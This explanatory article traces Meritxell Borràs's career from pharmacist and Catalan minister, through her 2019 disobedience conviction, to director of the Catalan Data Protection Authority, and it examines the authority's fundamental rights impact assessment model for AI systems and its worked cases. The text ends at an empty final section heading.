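# Meritxell Borràs: from Catalan government minister to director of the Catalan Data Protection Authority

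## What did Meritxell Borràs do before and during her time as a minister?

Meritxell Borràs i Solé (born 1964) is a Catalan politician and pharmacist who has directed the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) since February 2022. Before that, she spent two decades in elected office and a little over two years as a minister in the Catalan government. She is not Laura Borràs, a former president of the Catalan Parliament, or Meritxell Serret, who sat in the same cabinet in 2017.

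A data protection authority is an independent public body that checks whether organisations handle personal data lawfully and can penalise those that do not. Spain has more than one. APDCAT supervises Catalan public bodies and the private bodies that provide public services, while the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) covers the private sector and every public body not assigned to a regional authority. APDCAT works under an act of the Catalan Parliament, *Ley 32/2010, de 1 de octubre* (2010), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE.

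Most of the rules that these authorities enforce come from the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out when an organisation may collect and use information about people, and what those people may demand of it. The EU published it in May 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018 without needing a national law to give it force (Generalitat Valenciana, *Protecció de dades IV. Normativa d'interès*, 2022). The two years between those dates were for preparation, and Borràs was a minister for most of them. The EU's AI Act dates only from 2024. It puts stricter duties on AI systems in sensitive settings such as education, hiring or access to benefits, and it is the law Borràs now discusses most often when she speaks about AI.

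### Pharmacy and the drug industry

Borràs took a degree in pharmacy at the University of Barcelona in 1988, followed by a master's in business management there. The career summary that the Catalan Data Protection Authority published when she became director dates the master's to 1991, while other biographies give 1990. *Els diputats i els grups*, the register of members that the Parlament de Catalunya issues for each legislature, lists it as a master's in management for the pharmaceutical industry, which fits the jobs she held at the time. In 2010, she added a diploma in political leadership from the business school IESE.

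She worked as a product manager for two drug companies, Menarini and Almirall. The Parliament's early entries say she had also worked as a pharmacologist. APDCAT dates this period from 1989 to 1996. The Parlament de Catalunya's volume for 2006–2010 lists her at Menarini from 1986 to 1994 and at Almirall in 1995 and 1996, which would mean she started two years before she graduated. Both versions end in 1996, by which time she held two elected seats.

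### Councillor and member of Parliament

Borràs entered party politics in her teens. According to the Parliament's register, she joined the Nationalist Youth of Catalonia in 1980 and its parent party, Democratic Convergence of Catalonia (CDC), in 1982. CDC was a centre-right nationalist party that, for most of her career, ran in elections with a smaller Christian-democratic partner, Unió Democràtica de Catalunya, as Convergence and Union (CiU).

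In 1995 she won a seat on the city council of L'Hospitalet de Llobregat, her home town beside Barcelona, and a few months later a seat in the Catalan Parliament. That year she also sat on the provincial council of Barcelona. On the city council she became spokesperson for the CiU group, and she headed its list at the four local elections from 1999 to 2011 before standing down in 2015. The Parliament's register, compiled while she was serving, lists her as a councillor from 1995, and the election results match it, although APDCAT's summary gives her council years as 1996 to 2014. When she applied to run APDCAT, she presented this local experience as a qualification, since town councils are among the bodies it supervises.

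Her time in Parliament was interrupted twice, although the same summary describes her as a member from 1996 to 2015. Both interruptions came from the Catalan electoral system, in which voters choose a party list for their province and seats go to candidates in the order the party ranked them. When a member gives up a seat, the party's next available candidate takes it. In 1999 CiU placed Borràs 33rd in Barcelona and won 31 seats there, so she was out for some months, until Andreu Mas-Colell left his seat and she replaced him. The Parlament de Catalunya's record for that legislature dates her return to 1 February 2000.

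Her second absence was longer, at about a year and a half of the legislature. In 2003 she was 28th on the list, and CiU won only 25 seats in the province. The Parlament de Catalunya's next volume records that she returned on 4 May 2005, replacing Jaume Camps i Rovira. She kept her council seat during both absences. In the next three elections the party ranked her much higher, fourth in 2006 and 2010 and sixth in 2012, so her seat was not at risk.

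Borràs sat mainly on committees dealing with social policy, health and industry. In her first legislature she joined the committees on social policy and on industry, energy, trade and tourism, and then a committee set up to study AIDS, which suited her as a pharmacist. She also spent one month on the justice committee in late 1996 and three months on the culture committee. When she returned in 2000, she rejoined the social policy and industry committees and joined a standing committee on equality between women and men. She was also vice-president of a committee studying the situation of young people and secretary of a new AIDS committee, and left both posts in March 2002. She joined a committee on immigration in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010 she sat on the health committee throughout, on the environment and housing committee for about a year, and on the economy, finance and budget committee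 from 2008.

Some of this work was closer to what she does now, because it concerned the supervision of public bodies. In all four of those legislatures she belonged to the committee that oversaw the Catalan public broadcaster, and from November 1996 she sat on the committee dealing with the Síndic de Greuges, the Catalan ombudsman. Her entry does not list the standing committee on the information society in the 1999–2003 Parliament, which was the obvious place to deal with personal data at the time. The case that she knew about data protection therefore has to rest on what she did as a minister.

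### Minister of Governance

Borràs entered the government because the CiU federation broke up. CDC had supported full independence since late 2012, while most of Unió's leaders opposed it. On 17 June 2015, *CiU splits, Unió Ministers to quit Government* (Mateos and March, 2015) reported that Unió's three ministers would resign, including Joana Ortega, the vice-president, who was also in charge of public administration. President Artur Mas filled the vacancies from his own party and gave Borràs Ortega's department, but not the vice-presidency.

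Borràs became a minister in June 2015, although sources disagree about the month. APDCAT says she was appointed in July, and the online newspaper VilaWeb dates its report of the appointments, *The new government is united behind the goal of an independent state* (2015), to 22 July. But Catalan News' *New Catalan Ministers sworn in, creating “100% cohesive” government* (2015), published on the day of the swearing-in, dates it to Monday 22 June, and La Marea's *El viaje de Mas* (2015) gives the same day and date. The 22nd was a Monday in June and a Wednesday in July, so the July date on VilaWeb's page is probably a slip.

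Borràs was *consellera de Governació*, or Minister of Governance, responsible for public administration and relations with local councils. APDCAT's English summary gives her title as "Minister of the Interior", but that post, which has authority over the police, went to Jordi Jané in the June 2015 reshuffle.

The appointment was expected to be short, because Mas had set an election for 27 September. VilaWeb pointed out that the new ministers could not start any legislation, as only two plenary sessions remained before the vote. CDC ran in that election on a joint list, Junts pel Sí, with Republican Left of Catalonia and other supporters of independence. Borràs was one of several CDC members who lost their places on the list to independent candidates, so her time in Parliament ended in August 2015. She stayed on as a minister, first under Mas and then under his successor, Carles Puigdemont.

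Transparency was among her duties in those first months. APDCAT says she helped put the Catalan transparency law into practice across the government and helped town councils apply it, and the organisers of the trade fair MWC Barcelona say the same in a speaker's biography. She did not start the work with the councils, however. The Associació Catalana de Municipis, an association of local councils, describes a working group that drafted standard documents for them and studied the opinions of the data protection authorities. The group brought together officials from the Generalitat, the four provincial councils, the two municipal associations and others, under an agreement signed on 2 June 2015, twenty days before Borràs took office. She was responsible for transparency for less than seven months, because Puigdemont moved the brief elsewhere in January 2016.

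Puigdemont made that change through *Decreto 2/2016, de 13 de enero* (2016), published in the Diari Oficial de la Generalitat de Catalunya, which moved transparency and institutional relations to a new department that also handled foreign affairs. Borràs's department became Governance, Public Administrations and Housing. Its responsibilities included the civil service, electronic administration, cooperation with local councils, elections and religious affairs, as well as public housing, land for homes, building standards and the renovation of old neighbourhoods. The decree lists a separate Department of the Interior, responsible for public safety, traffic and emergencies, so Borràs was not the interior minister.

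Borràs was a minister without a break from June 2015 to October 2017, but some biographies date her ministry to 2016–2017 because she held two portfolios. EveryPolitician, a database that draws on Wikidata, lists only the second, from 14 January 2016 to 27 October 2017. The Generalitat de Catalunya's own register of senior posts is less accurate, listing her ministerial term as July to December 2017.

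Borràs also became responsible for housing, which included a politically difficult bill. In 2016 the government drafted a law to protect the right to housing of people at risk of losing their homes. It had 18 articles and an annex listing the municipalities where demand for housing was strongest. The draft went to APDCAT for an opinion. According to the authority's *Informe sobre l’Avantprojecte de llei de mesures de protecció del dret* (2016), it arrived without the general report and the impact assessment that should explain such a bill. The opinion does not show how much of the drafting Borràs did.

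### The GDPR training and the link with APDCAT

Her ministry's work most directly relevant to her present post was training public employees in the GDPR. The decree of January 2016 attached the School of Public Administration of Catalonia, which trains the staff of public bodies, to her department. The EU published the regulation four months later, and Catalan administrations had two years to learn it. According to APDCAT, it and the school jointly promoted training on the new rules in 2016.

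The biographies differ on how much of this was her own work. According to APDCAT's, she led the school from the ministry, and the school and the authority jointly promoted the courses. MWC Barcelona's shorter biography says she "led the training" herself. APDCAT's account is more careful and probably more accurate, because a minister answers for a school in her department but does not teach its courses or write its materials. Neither biography gives the number of courses or people trained, so the scale of the effort is hard to judge.

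Others were preparing for the GDPR at the same time. The Catalan Parliament passed a resolution, quoted in a legal opinion by the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), urging the government to analyse the regulation so that it could adopt measures on notifying exchanges of personal data between public administrations. *Memoria 2016*, the annual report of the Basque authority, the Agencia Vasca de Protección de Datos, describes a working group with the AEPD and APDCAT that met several times to study how to apply the new law. It seems likely that the authorities provided the legal expertise and that Borràs's department supplied the school and its access to public employees.

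According to APDCAT's summary, the authority was also formally linked to her department during her second portfolio, and she came to know the institution closely as a result. The Generalitat de Catalunya's draft budget for 2016 is consistent with this link, since it places under her department a programme concerned with how public bodies collect and process information.

The law that created APDCAT's predecessor, the Catalan Data Protection Agency, required it to act with full independence from the public administrations and left it to a regulation to determine the department through which it would deal with the government. Under that model, the minister connects the authority with the government but has no power to tell it how to decide a case. Through this arrangement, Borràs became familiar with the authority's work but gained no experience of doing it. The authority linked to the government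 through her department also supervised the public bodies for which she was responsible.

### The referendum and her dismissal

Her last months as minister came during the conflict over independence. In June 2017 Puigdemont announced a referendum for 1 October. On 6 September the Catalan Parliament passed a law authorising it, which required only a simple majority and set no minimum turnout. Spain's Constitutional Court suspended the law the next day. Spanish police arrested Catalan officials to try to stop the preparations.

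The decree of January 2016 had made Borràs's department responsible for elections, but it was issued twenty months before the referendum and does not show who in the department ordered what in 2017. In 2019 the Supreme Court convicted her of disobedience for her part in the government's defiance of the Constitutional Court.

The vote went ahead, but opponents of independence boycotted it. Turnout was 43%, and 92% of those who voted backed independence. Police used force to stop voting in some places, and around 900 people were injured. On 27 October the Catalan Parliament declared independence, again with the opposition absent. The Spanish Senate almost immediately invoked article 155 of the constitution, under which the Spanish government removed Puigdemont and all his ministers, including Borràs, and took over the Generalitat. Direct rule lasted until June 2018, when Jordi Puigneró succeeded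 Borràs.

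## How did a convicted former minister come to direct the data protection authority?

Borràs took office as director of APDCAT just over four years after she was dismissed as a minister. In that time she spent a month in prison awaiting trial, lost the right to hold office and regained it.

### The criminal case

On 30 October 2017, three days after Borràs's dismissal, Spain's attorney general filed a criminal complaint against all the former ministers for rebellion, sedition and misuse of public funds. The complaint went to the National Court in Madrid, where judge Carmen Lamela sent Borràs to prison on 2 November. She stayed in Alcalá-Meco prison until 4 December, Camps reported in *Former ministers Mundó, Borràs and Vila sentenced* for the Catalan public broadcaster. By then the Supreme Court had taken over the case, and its investigating judge, Pablo Llarena, released her on bail of €100,000.

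She faced fewer charges as the case went on. In March 2018 Llarena indicted her for disobedience and misuse of public funds, but not for rebellion, with which he charged only Puigdemont and twelve others. He also required 14 former members of the government, including Borràs, to post a joint bond of about €2.1 million to cover any money they might have to repay.

At the trial in 2019, the public prosecutors and the lawyers for the Spanish state each asked for Borràs to serve seven years in prison for misuse of public funds. For disobedience, which carries no prison term, they asked for a fine and a temporary ban from office. Spanish law also allows people and organisations to prosecute a crime even if they are not its victims. The far-right party Vox used this procedure to add a charge of criminal organisation, and asked for a 24-year prison sentence.

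On 14 October 2019, Spain's Supreme Court sentenced nine of the twelve defendants to between nine and thirteen years in prison for sedition, four of them also for misuse of public funds (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 459/2019*, 2019). It convicted Borràs and two other former ministers, Carles Mundó and Santi Vila, only of disobedience, and acquitted her of misusing public funds and of belonging to a criminal organisation.

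The conviction rested mainly on two decrees of 6 September 2017, one calling the referendum and the other setting the rules for it. The Constitutional Court had repeatedly warned the ministers in personal notices that they had to stop any initiative that ignored its rulings and could face criminal charges if they did not. Borràs and her colleagues approved the decrees anyway, and the court suspended both the next day.

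Borràs admitted at the trial that she had signed the decree calling the vote. The Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 34/2021, de 17 de febrero de 2021* (2021), the ruling on her later appeal, sets out her defence. She said she had faced a dilemma between the mandate of an absolute majority in the Catalan Parliament and the orders of a court that had become highly politicised. She also argued that her signature was only a gesture, because a decree needs only the signatures of the president and the responsible minister to be valid. The Supreme Court answered that a decree is a collective decision of the whole government, and that doubts about a court's political legitimacy never justify disobeying it.

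Borràs denied that her department had paid for any part of the referendum. Her lawyer, Judit Gené, told the court that the prosecution had not proved any such spending, according to Camps.

The Tribunal Supremo fined her €200 a day for ten months, or €60,000, twice the daily rate the public prosecutors had requested. It also barred her for one year and eight months from elected office and from government functions at national, regional and local level. Camps's article at one point mistakenly describes this as a prison term, but Borràs was in prison only before the trial.

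### The appeal, the end of the ban and the amnesty

Borràs appealed to the Constitutional Court in March 2020. She argued that the High Court of Justice of Catalonia should have tried her, which would have left her a higher court to appeal to, and that the Supreme Court had not properly explained the size of her fine. The Constitutional Court rejected both arguments in February 2021. It held that the Supreme Court could try her together with defendants who had to be tried there because they were members of Parliament. It also accepted that her ministerial income of more than €110,000 a year was a sufficient basis for the amount of the fine. Vox took part in these proceedings too and asked the court to dismiss her appeal.

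Her ban ended on 9 June 2021, according to Catalan News' *Ex-ministers who avoided jail in Catalan trial complete 20-month disqualification* (2021). That was six months before the parties agreed to put her in charge of APDCAT and more than eight months before she took office, so the sentence did not legally prevent her appointment.

She probably did not need Spain's 2024 amnesty for offences connected with the independence campaign. Ara's *Why has the Supreme Court now opened the amnesty tap?* explains that Mundó never had to apply for it, because he completed his sentence in 2021 and a criminal record for disobedience expires after three years. The article does not discuss Borràs, but she received the same sentence as Mundó and finished it on the same day.

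### The deal and the vote

Borràs left politics after her time in prison. Before her appointment, she worked at the University of Vic–Central University of Catalonia, where she coordinated the development of corporate policy.

The law on APDCAT, published in the BOE, sets out how the Catalan Parliament chooses a director:

- The Data Protection Advisory Board, a body attached to APDCAT, proposes one or more candidates. They must have full civil and political rights and experience in data protection.
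- The candidates appear before a parliamentary committee, whose members can question them about their training, career and merits.
- The full Parliament votes. A candidate needs three-fifths of the votes or, failing that, an absolute majority of all members in a second vote at the same sitting.

Political bodies choose most of the board's members. Parliament and the Catalan government choose three each, and local councils choose two. The universities' council appoints an expert in fundamental rights and an expert in computing. The other seats go to a learned society, a consumer representative and the head of the Catalan statistics institute. An APDCAT official acts as secretary.

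The parties had agreed on Borràs's appointment before this procedure began. On 22 December 2021, Republican Left of Catalonia (ERC), Junts per Catalunya (Puigdemont's party) and the Catalan Socialists (PSC) reached a deal to fill posts at several public bodies whose terms had run out. Ara's *Catalan Government and PSC agree on Esther Giménez-Salinas to replace Rafael Ribó* (2021) reported that the deal included a new ombudsman, the heads of the public broadcaster and the media regulator, and Borràs at APDCAT. The parties also agreed on posts at the public auditor, the commission on access to public information and the Statutory Guarantees Council, which checks whether Catalan laws are constitutional. The formal steps for each body were to start in January 2022.

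The deal crossed the main divide in Catalan politics, because the PSC opposes independence. The parties negotiated Borràs's appointment along with many other posts, and nothing in Ara's account suggests that they compared her with other candidates.

Borràs appeared before the Committee on Institutional Affairs on 7 February 2022. According to the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), she defended her leadership ability and her knowledge of data protection and its rules, citing her years in local and Catalan politics, her department's link with APDCAT and the 2016 GDPR training. The law does not specify how much or what kind of experience a director needs, so a minister's dealings with the authority could be enough.

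Parliament elected her on 10 February and she took office on 22 February. APDCAT identifies the decision as Resolution 231/XIV, but does not give the vote count or name the parties that opposed her. ERC, Junts and the PSC had won 98 of the 135 seats at the 2021 election, more than the 81 needed for a three-fifths majority, so they could have elected her on their own.

A director serves for five years and can be re-elected once. Borràs's first term therefore ends in February 2027. Parliament does not always replace people on time. When the parties made their deal in 2021, the ombudsman's renewal had been pending for two years.

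### What APDCAT can and cannot do

APDCAT also oversees companies that the Catalan government or local councils own, mostly fund or control, and every university in the Catalan system, including the private ones. A private company that provides a public service comes under APDCAT only for the data it uses in that service. APDCAT has no authority over banks, social networks or Spanish ministries.

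The authority has broad powers within those limits. Its inspectors can enter premises, examine computers and demand documents. It handles complaints from people who have asked a public body to show, correct or delete their data and been refused, and it has six months to decide each one. It also carries out audits, answers questions from public bodies and must give an opinion on draft Catalan laws that affect personal data. In very serious cases, the director can order an organisation to stop using data unlawfully, and can block the files if it does not obey.

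The penalties are weaker for public bodies than for private ones. The law published in the BOE provides for fines when the data belong to a private organisation. If a town council or government department breaks the rules, the director declares the breach, orders the body to correct the effects and can propose disciplinary action against the staff responsible. Most organisations APDCAT supervises are public, so much of its influence depends on their willingness to comply.

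The director makes these decisions herself and may not accept instructions from anyone. She cannot belong to a political party, hold elected office or do other paid work. But APDCAT depends on the Catalan government for money. It drafts its own budget, which the government includes in the general budget that goes to Parliament.

### Her programme and first years

The Catalan Data Protection Authority listed seven lines of action that Borràs announced at her hearing:

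- training for the people who use information systems, including children;
- spreading knowledge of data protection in society, especially among older people;
- training trainers, and working with universities and other organisations;
- closer relations with other data protection authorities in Spain and abroad;
- networks of data protection officers, the people who oversee compliance inside each organisation;
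- using penalties to teach, by drawing a lesson from each case that others can apply;
- cooperation with the bodies responsible for cybersecurity.

Four of the seven concern training or networks, and none mentions AI. Later in 2022 she told Parliament that APDCAT wanted to deal with the effects of "emerging technologies" on people's rights and was preparing a new strategic plan.

She made that remark while presenting APDCAT's 2021 annual report at a hearing where she also discussed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to the contents of a phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found that someone had used such spyware against dozens of people connected with the Catalan independence movement. According to APDCAT, Borràs asked Parliament to ban systematic spying with tools of this kind. She argued that it exposes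 information about people's political opinions and health, which the law specially protects, and affects everyone who has been in contact with the phone's owner. She cited the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions use personal data, that national security does not excuse systematic use.

APDCAT could do little about the case because it has no authority over Spain's intelligence service or a foreign software company. Borràs used the hearing to ask for full powers and more resources. Many of the targets came from the political movement she had belonged to as a minister, so she could be accused of partisanship. She said the case should concern everyone, whatever their ideology.

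The attack on Hospital Clínic, a large public hospital in Barcelona, was a more typical case for the authority. Hackers stole and leaked the data of thousands of patients in 2023. While presenting the report for 2022, Borràs told Parliament that APDCAT had opened a preliminary inquiry into whether the hospital and its associated organisations had had adequate security before the attack for such a large amount of health data. She said the hospital had reported the breach within the legal deadline and had acted diligently once it knew of it. APDCAT had not yet decided whether to open proceedings that could lead to a penalty.

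Her handling of the case was cautious and fitted the law, because a hospital can be the victim of a crime and still have failed to protect its patients' data. She also had figures showing a wider problem. In 2022 organisations reported 21% more security breaches to APDCAT than the year before, and cyberattacks caused more than a third of them. The breaches affected the data of over 800,000 people. APDCAT opened 54% more penalty proceedings that year, most often finding breaches of confidentiality. This increase suggests that her programme's emphasis on training did not replace enforcement, although it does not show how much of the increase was due to her.

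At the same hearing she warned that more and more organisations were considering facial recognition for everyday purposes without offering an alternative. She mentioned the risks of discrimination and mistaken identification, and asked that people always have another way to get a product or service.

### The dispute over her suitability

The objections to her appointment came up again on 26 March 2026, when she appeared before a committee of the Spanish Congress that was examining a bill on digital services and the media. According to the Congress's transcript, the Vox deputy Rodríguez Almeida spoke almost entirely about Borràs, and the chair interrupted him to ask him to return to the bill.

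Rodríguez Almeida said that Borràs had no technical background and owed her post to political activism. He told the committee that someone convicted of disobeying the law could not credibly demand that others obey it. He also recalled that she had told the judge at her trial that she had left active politics and would not return, and he accused her of mocking the court.

He then claimed that the AEPD had given her a warning, while she was a minister, over irregular use of the electoral roll in the 2017 referendum. He mentioned transfers of data to third parties and a risk of fines of up to €600,000, but did not say that she had been fined. He also said that APDCAT had recently opened investigations into tools that let citizens check how public bodies spend subsidies. He cited no document or case number for either claim.

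De Olano, a deputy from the conservative People's Party, also objected to her presence. He said it would be hard to find anyone less suitable to talk about democratic governance than a person convicted of disobeying the Constitutional Court. He did not repeat the claims about the electoral roll or the subsidies.

Borràs replied that the committee of the Catalan Parliament had judged her suitable, and that the two deputies disliked seeing Catalonia decide the matter for itself. On the referendum data, she said that an investigation into a possible disclosure of secrets had come to nothing, and that APDCAT had acted correctly. Pilar Calvo, a deputy for Junts, defended her, saying that her answers to the committee had shown her competence.

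Borràs's reply about the data did not address the accusation. Rodríguez Almeida had cited an administrative warning from the AEPD, and Borràs answered with the outcome of a criminal investigation. APDCAT's conduct in 2017 was not in question either, and she was not its director then. She did not respond to the claim about subsidies. Even if that claim is true, investigating such a tool may be justified, because lists of people who receive public money can contain personal data, and opening an investigation is not a finding against anybody.

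The Vox deputy also overstated his case. When Borràs cited the Catalan Parliament's decision, he answered that many in the majority that elected her held their seats thanks to the amnesty. That cannot be true of the February 2022 vote, because the amnesty law came more than two years later. His complaint that she had returned to politics is more debatable. The law keeps the director out of party politics, but three parties chose her in a political deal.

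His point about her technical background was fair in 2022 but weaker by 2026, when she had directed APDCAT for four years. The conviction is harder to dismiss, because APDCAT cannot fine public bodies that break the rules and relies on officials to carry out its decisions, and the Supreme Court convicted Borràs of openly refusing to carry out another institution's decisions. The law treats such a conviction as serious, since Parliament can remove a serving director by a three-fifths majority after a final conviction for an intentional offence. But it does not exclude a candidate who already has such a conviction and has regained her rights, so Parliament was free to elect her in 2022.

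## How does Borràs want AI systems checked for harm to people's rights?

Borràs wants organisations to assess a risky AI system before they use it, looking at each right separately, and to change the design where they find a serious problem. Since January 2025 she has promoted one method for this, the Catalan model for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), at home and at meetings of regulators abroad.

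Borràs's 2022 programme did not include AI. Her warning to Parliament about facial recognition was an early sign of her interest in it. The authority had looked at AI before she arrived, in a 2020 report on automated decisions in Catalonia. Work on the FRIA model began in 2024 in DPD en xarxa, APDCAT's network of data protection officers from public and private organisations. Borràs and Josep Rull, the president of the Catalan Parliament, presided over the model's presentation at the Parliament on 28 January 2025, International Data Protection Day.

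### What the law requires

Article 27 of the AI Act makes some organisations carry out a FRIA. The European Commission's original proposal contained no such duty, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require an assessment for every high-risk system. The final text is much narrower. As the constitutional lawyer Pere Simón Castellano, in *L'avaluació d'impacte en els drets fonamentals de l'ús d'intel·ligència artificial*, explains, it applies to three groups of "deployers", the organisations that put a system to use:

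- public bodies that use high-risk AI;
- private bodies that provide public services, such as subsidised private universities;
- any organisation that uses AI to judge whether people are creditworthy, or to set prices and assess risks in life and health insurance.

A town council that wants to use an algorithm to distribute social aid therefore has to do a FRIA, but a private manufacturer that uses AI to sort job applications normally does not.

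The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, and who is likely to be affected. It must also identify the risks to those people's rights, explain how staff will supervise the system, and say what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer reports the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. If the system uses personal data, the GDPR may also require a data protection impact assessment, an older and narrower check that the FRIA supplements.

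The duty applies to the first use of a system. Deployers can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, and must update the information when circumstances change. Simón Castellano fears that this wording does not clearly require regular reviews and could lead to "cosmetic" compliance. The law does not specify how to measure a risk to a right, and leaves the EU's AI Office to draw up a questionnaire. APDCAT produced its model before any European guidance existed.

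In November 2025, ARA's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, an article based on an interview with Borràs, gave August 2026 as the starting date and incorrectly stated that all high-risk systems would need the assessment. APDCAT gave the same date in its account of a forum in Mataró, but said the duty fell on "developers" rather than deployers.

That date moved in May 2026, when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political agreement to simplify the AI Act. Universitat de Lleida's *Nou acord europeu sobre intel·ligència artificial* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's announcement, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for rules on high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and migration. The FRIA requirement is one of those rules, so public bodies have sixteen more months to prepare.

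### How the model works

*Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method's three phases in a short guide with a template and four worked cases.

The first phase is planning and risk identification. A team answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose and data, the rights it could affect, the safeguards already in place and the people who should have a say. The team considers faults in the system itself, such as unrepresentative training data, and problems in its surroundings, such as a hospital scanner whose poor images make a good cancer-detection tool fail. If the system clearly poses no risk to anyone's rights, the team can stop there.

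In the second phase, the team analyses the risk to each right it has identified. It rates four variables as low, medium, high or very high:

| Variable | What the team estimates | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Unlikely or very unlikely | Very likely |
| Exposure | How many of the people concerned it could affect | Few or very few | Almost all |
| Gravity | How badly it would affect their rights | Minor harm | Serious or even irreversible harm |
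| Effort | How hard it would be to undo | Easy, such as correcting information | Impossible, such as a death |

The team combines probability and exposure to get the likelihood of harm, and gravity and effort to get its severity. It then combines likelihood and severity into a risk level for that right. For each combination it uses a four-by-four grid. For example, a high probability of harming very few people gives a medium likelihood. Exposure refers only to the people on whom the organisation will use the system, so a tool for a small group can still score very high. Mantelero and colleagues chose four levels partly because assessors may be drawn to the middle of a scale that has a midpoint.

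Under the model, the team must rate the risk to each right and cannot give the whole system a single score. A low risk to data protection cannot cancel out a high risk to freedom of expression, because the law protects each right separately. The team can weigh competing rights against each other, but only after rating the risk to each.

In the third phase, mitigation, the team chooses measures to reduce each risk, applies them and monitors the system. It also estimates the remaining risk, so that others can compare the levels before and after. If the remaining risk is too high, the team changes the design and repeats the assessment. The model sets no fixed threshold for acceptable risk, so this decision still depends on the organisation's judgement.

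Mantelero and colleagues estimate that people with suitable experience can complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each, and they conclude that the law does not impose an excessive burden. Their estimate is probably optimistic for a small town council, because the project's teams could discuss their work with a FRIA expert and specialists from the other organisations.

### The cancer-imaging case

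One of the four cases concerns a tool that analyses medical images of people with cancer. It predicts how they will respond to treatment, what side effects they will have and how their condition will develop over five years, so that doctors can avoid overtreating them. The developers trained it on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries and planned to test it in hospitals on other continents.

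In the planning phase, the team noted that the developers intended to offer the tool worldwide and that all the patients were vulnerable because of their illness. The team identified risks to data protection, non-discrimination and health.

Discrimination was the clearest risk. Medical images can differ with patients' ethnicity, so a tool trained on European patients may be less accurate for other ethnic groups. The team rated the probability high and the exposure very high, since the problem could affect everyone in those groups. It rated the gravity very high, because they could receive worse cancer care, and the effort high, because the developers might have to retrain the tool. The overall risk was very high.

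To reduce the risk, the team proposed adding data from the under-represented groups. It estimated that both the probability and the effort would then drop to low. The harm would still be grave for any patient who suffered it, so the overall risk fell only to medium.

The risk to health proved harder to reduce, because a wrong prediction can lead to useless or harmful treatment. The team proposed telling doctors what kinds of errors the tool makes and treating fast-moving cancers separately. Even so, the risk fell to medium only for European patients whose later check-ups could correct a mistake. For everyone else it fell from very high to high.

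These lower ratings are forecasts, and the published case does not include results from a retrained tool. It names patients' associations as groups that should take part but does not describe any consultation with them.

Borràs gave ARA a simpler account, in which the developers had used data only from white patients and then extended the study to other continents because of what the assessment found. Mantelero and colleagues do not describe the patients as white, and list only sex, age and country as demographic data. They also say the tests outside Europe were part of the project's plan and were the reason discrimination was a risk. Borràs was right about the underlying problem, but the case does not show that the FRIA caused the study to expand.

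### Students, employees and older people

The other cases concern a university system that predicts which students will drop out, a company's tool for filling vacancies and a voice assistant for older people.

Borràs's example of "traffic lights" comes from a university system meant to show each student's situation in green, yellow or red, so that staff could help those in difficulty. Borràs told ARA that the colours discouraged both students and teachers and that this affected the right to education.

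The published assessment differs on two points. The team decided that the system did not affect the right to education, because it did not restrict access to education. Instead, the team found risks to dignity, privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Mantelero and colleagues also describe the discouragement as something the team foresaw while discussing the design, not an effect anyone had observed.

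Because of the assessment, the team hid the colours from students to protect them from stress, and showed teachers only whole-class figures so that they would not unconsciously stigmatise weaker students. Only tutors could see individual predictions. This outcome is better evidence for the method than Borràs's version, because the assessment led to changes before the system could harm anyone. The risk to dignity fell from medium to low, but the other three risks stayed at medium.

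The recruitment tool ranks a company's employees by how well they are likely to suit a vacancy, and the human resources department makes the decision. The company rated every risk as low, partly because it had already checked the tool for bias. It did not publish the results of those checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the low rating is justified.

Atenea, the voice assistant, is designed to reduce isolation. It runs on a tablet and lets people over 65 who live alone call relatives, contact emergency services or book a doctor's appointment by speaking. The assessment found that it could exclude people who have speech difficulties or do not speak Catalan or Spanish well.

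APDCAT has said the group tested the method on five cases. Mantelero and colleagues explain that they left some cases out for confidentiality and were still working on others. Borràs has invited other organisations to propose new cases.

### Who made the model

The method came from a project led by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, not from Borràs. He based it on his earlier research, including *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024). Joana Marí, APDCAT's data protection officer and head of strategic projects, coordinated the project with him.

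The practical cases came from members of the network. Mantelero's four co-authors work at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, the University of Barcelona, CaixaBank and the town council of Sant Feliu de Llobregat. The guide also lists participants from other universities, the health sector and the Catalan government, but not Borràs.

Borràs's role was to sponsor and promote the work. According to APDCAT, at the presentation in Parliament she thanked the data protection officers and credited Mantelero and Marí with leading and coordinating the project. Her support mattered because APDCAT ran the network in which the group worked and she had access to other regulators. The guide includes a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily APDCAT's.

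### Have other countries adopted it?

ARA reported that the Basque Country, Croatia, Malta and Brazil had "adopted" the model, and Borràs told the newspaper that some countries had made it their own. She had earlier used the word "adopted" of the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities in APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), which she submitted to an international association of privacy regulators.

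The Basque authority signed an agreement with APDCAT in June 2025. AVPD (2025) said the aim was to encourage Basque organisations to use the model as their reference method. Croatia's authority has published a full translation on its website, which makes the method easier to use but does not oblige anyone to use it.

Malta became involved later. In June 2025 its Information and Data Protection Commissioner (IDPC) was still considering a workshop to introduce the model, according to IDPC's *Commissioner participates in panel discussion organised by MITLA on FRIA* (2025). The workshop took place in October with Mantelero, and IDPC (2025) reported that he recommended doing a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) even where the law does not require one.

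The claim about Brazil rests on APDCAT's own statements. In its account of a workshop in Gibraltar, APDCAT says it has signed collaboration agreements with the Brazilian and Basque authorities to make the model a reference in their areas, and that Croatia and Malta "recommend" it. "Recommend" is more accurate than "adopted". APDCAT also reports that the Catalan government is including the model in its plans for governing AI.

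### Strengths and limits

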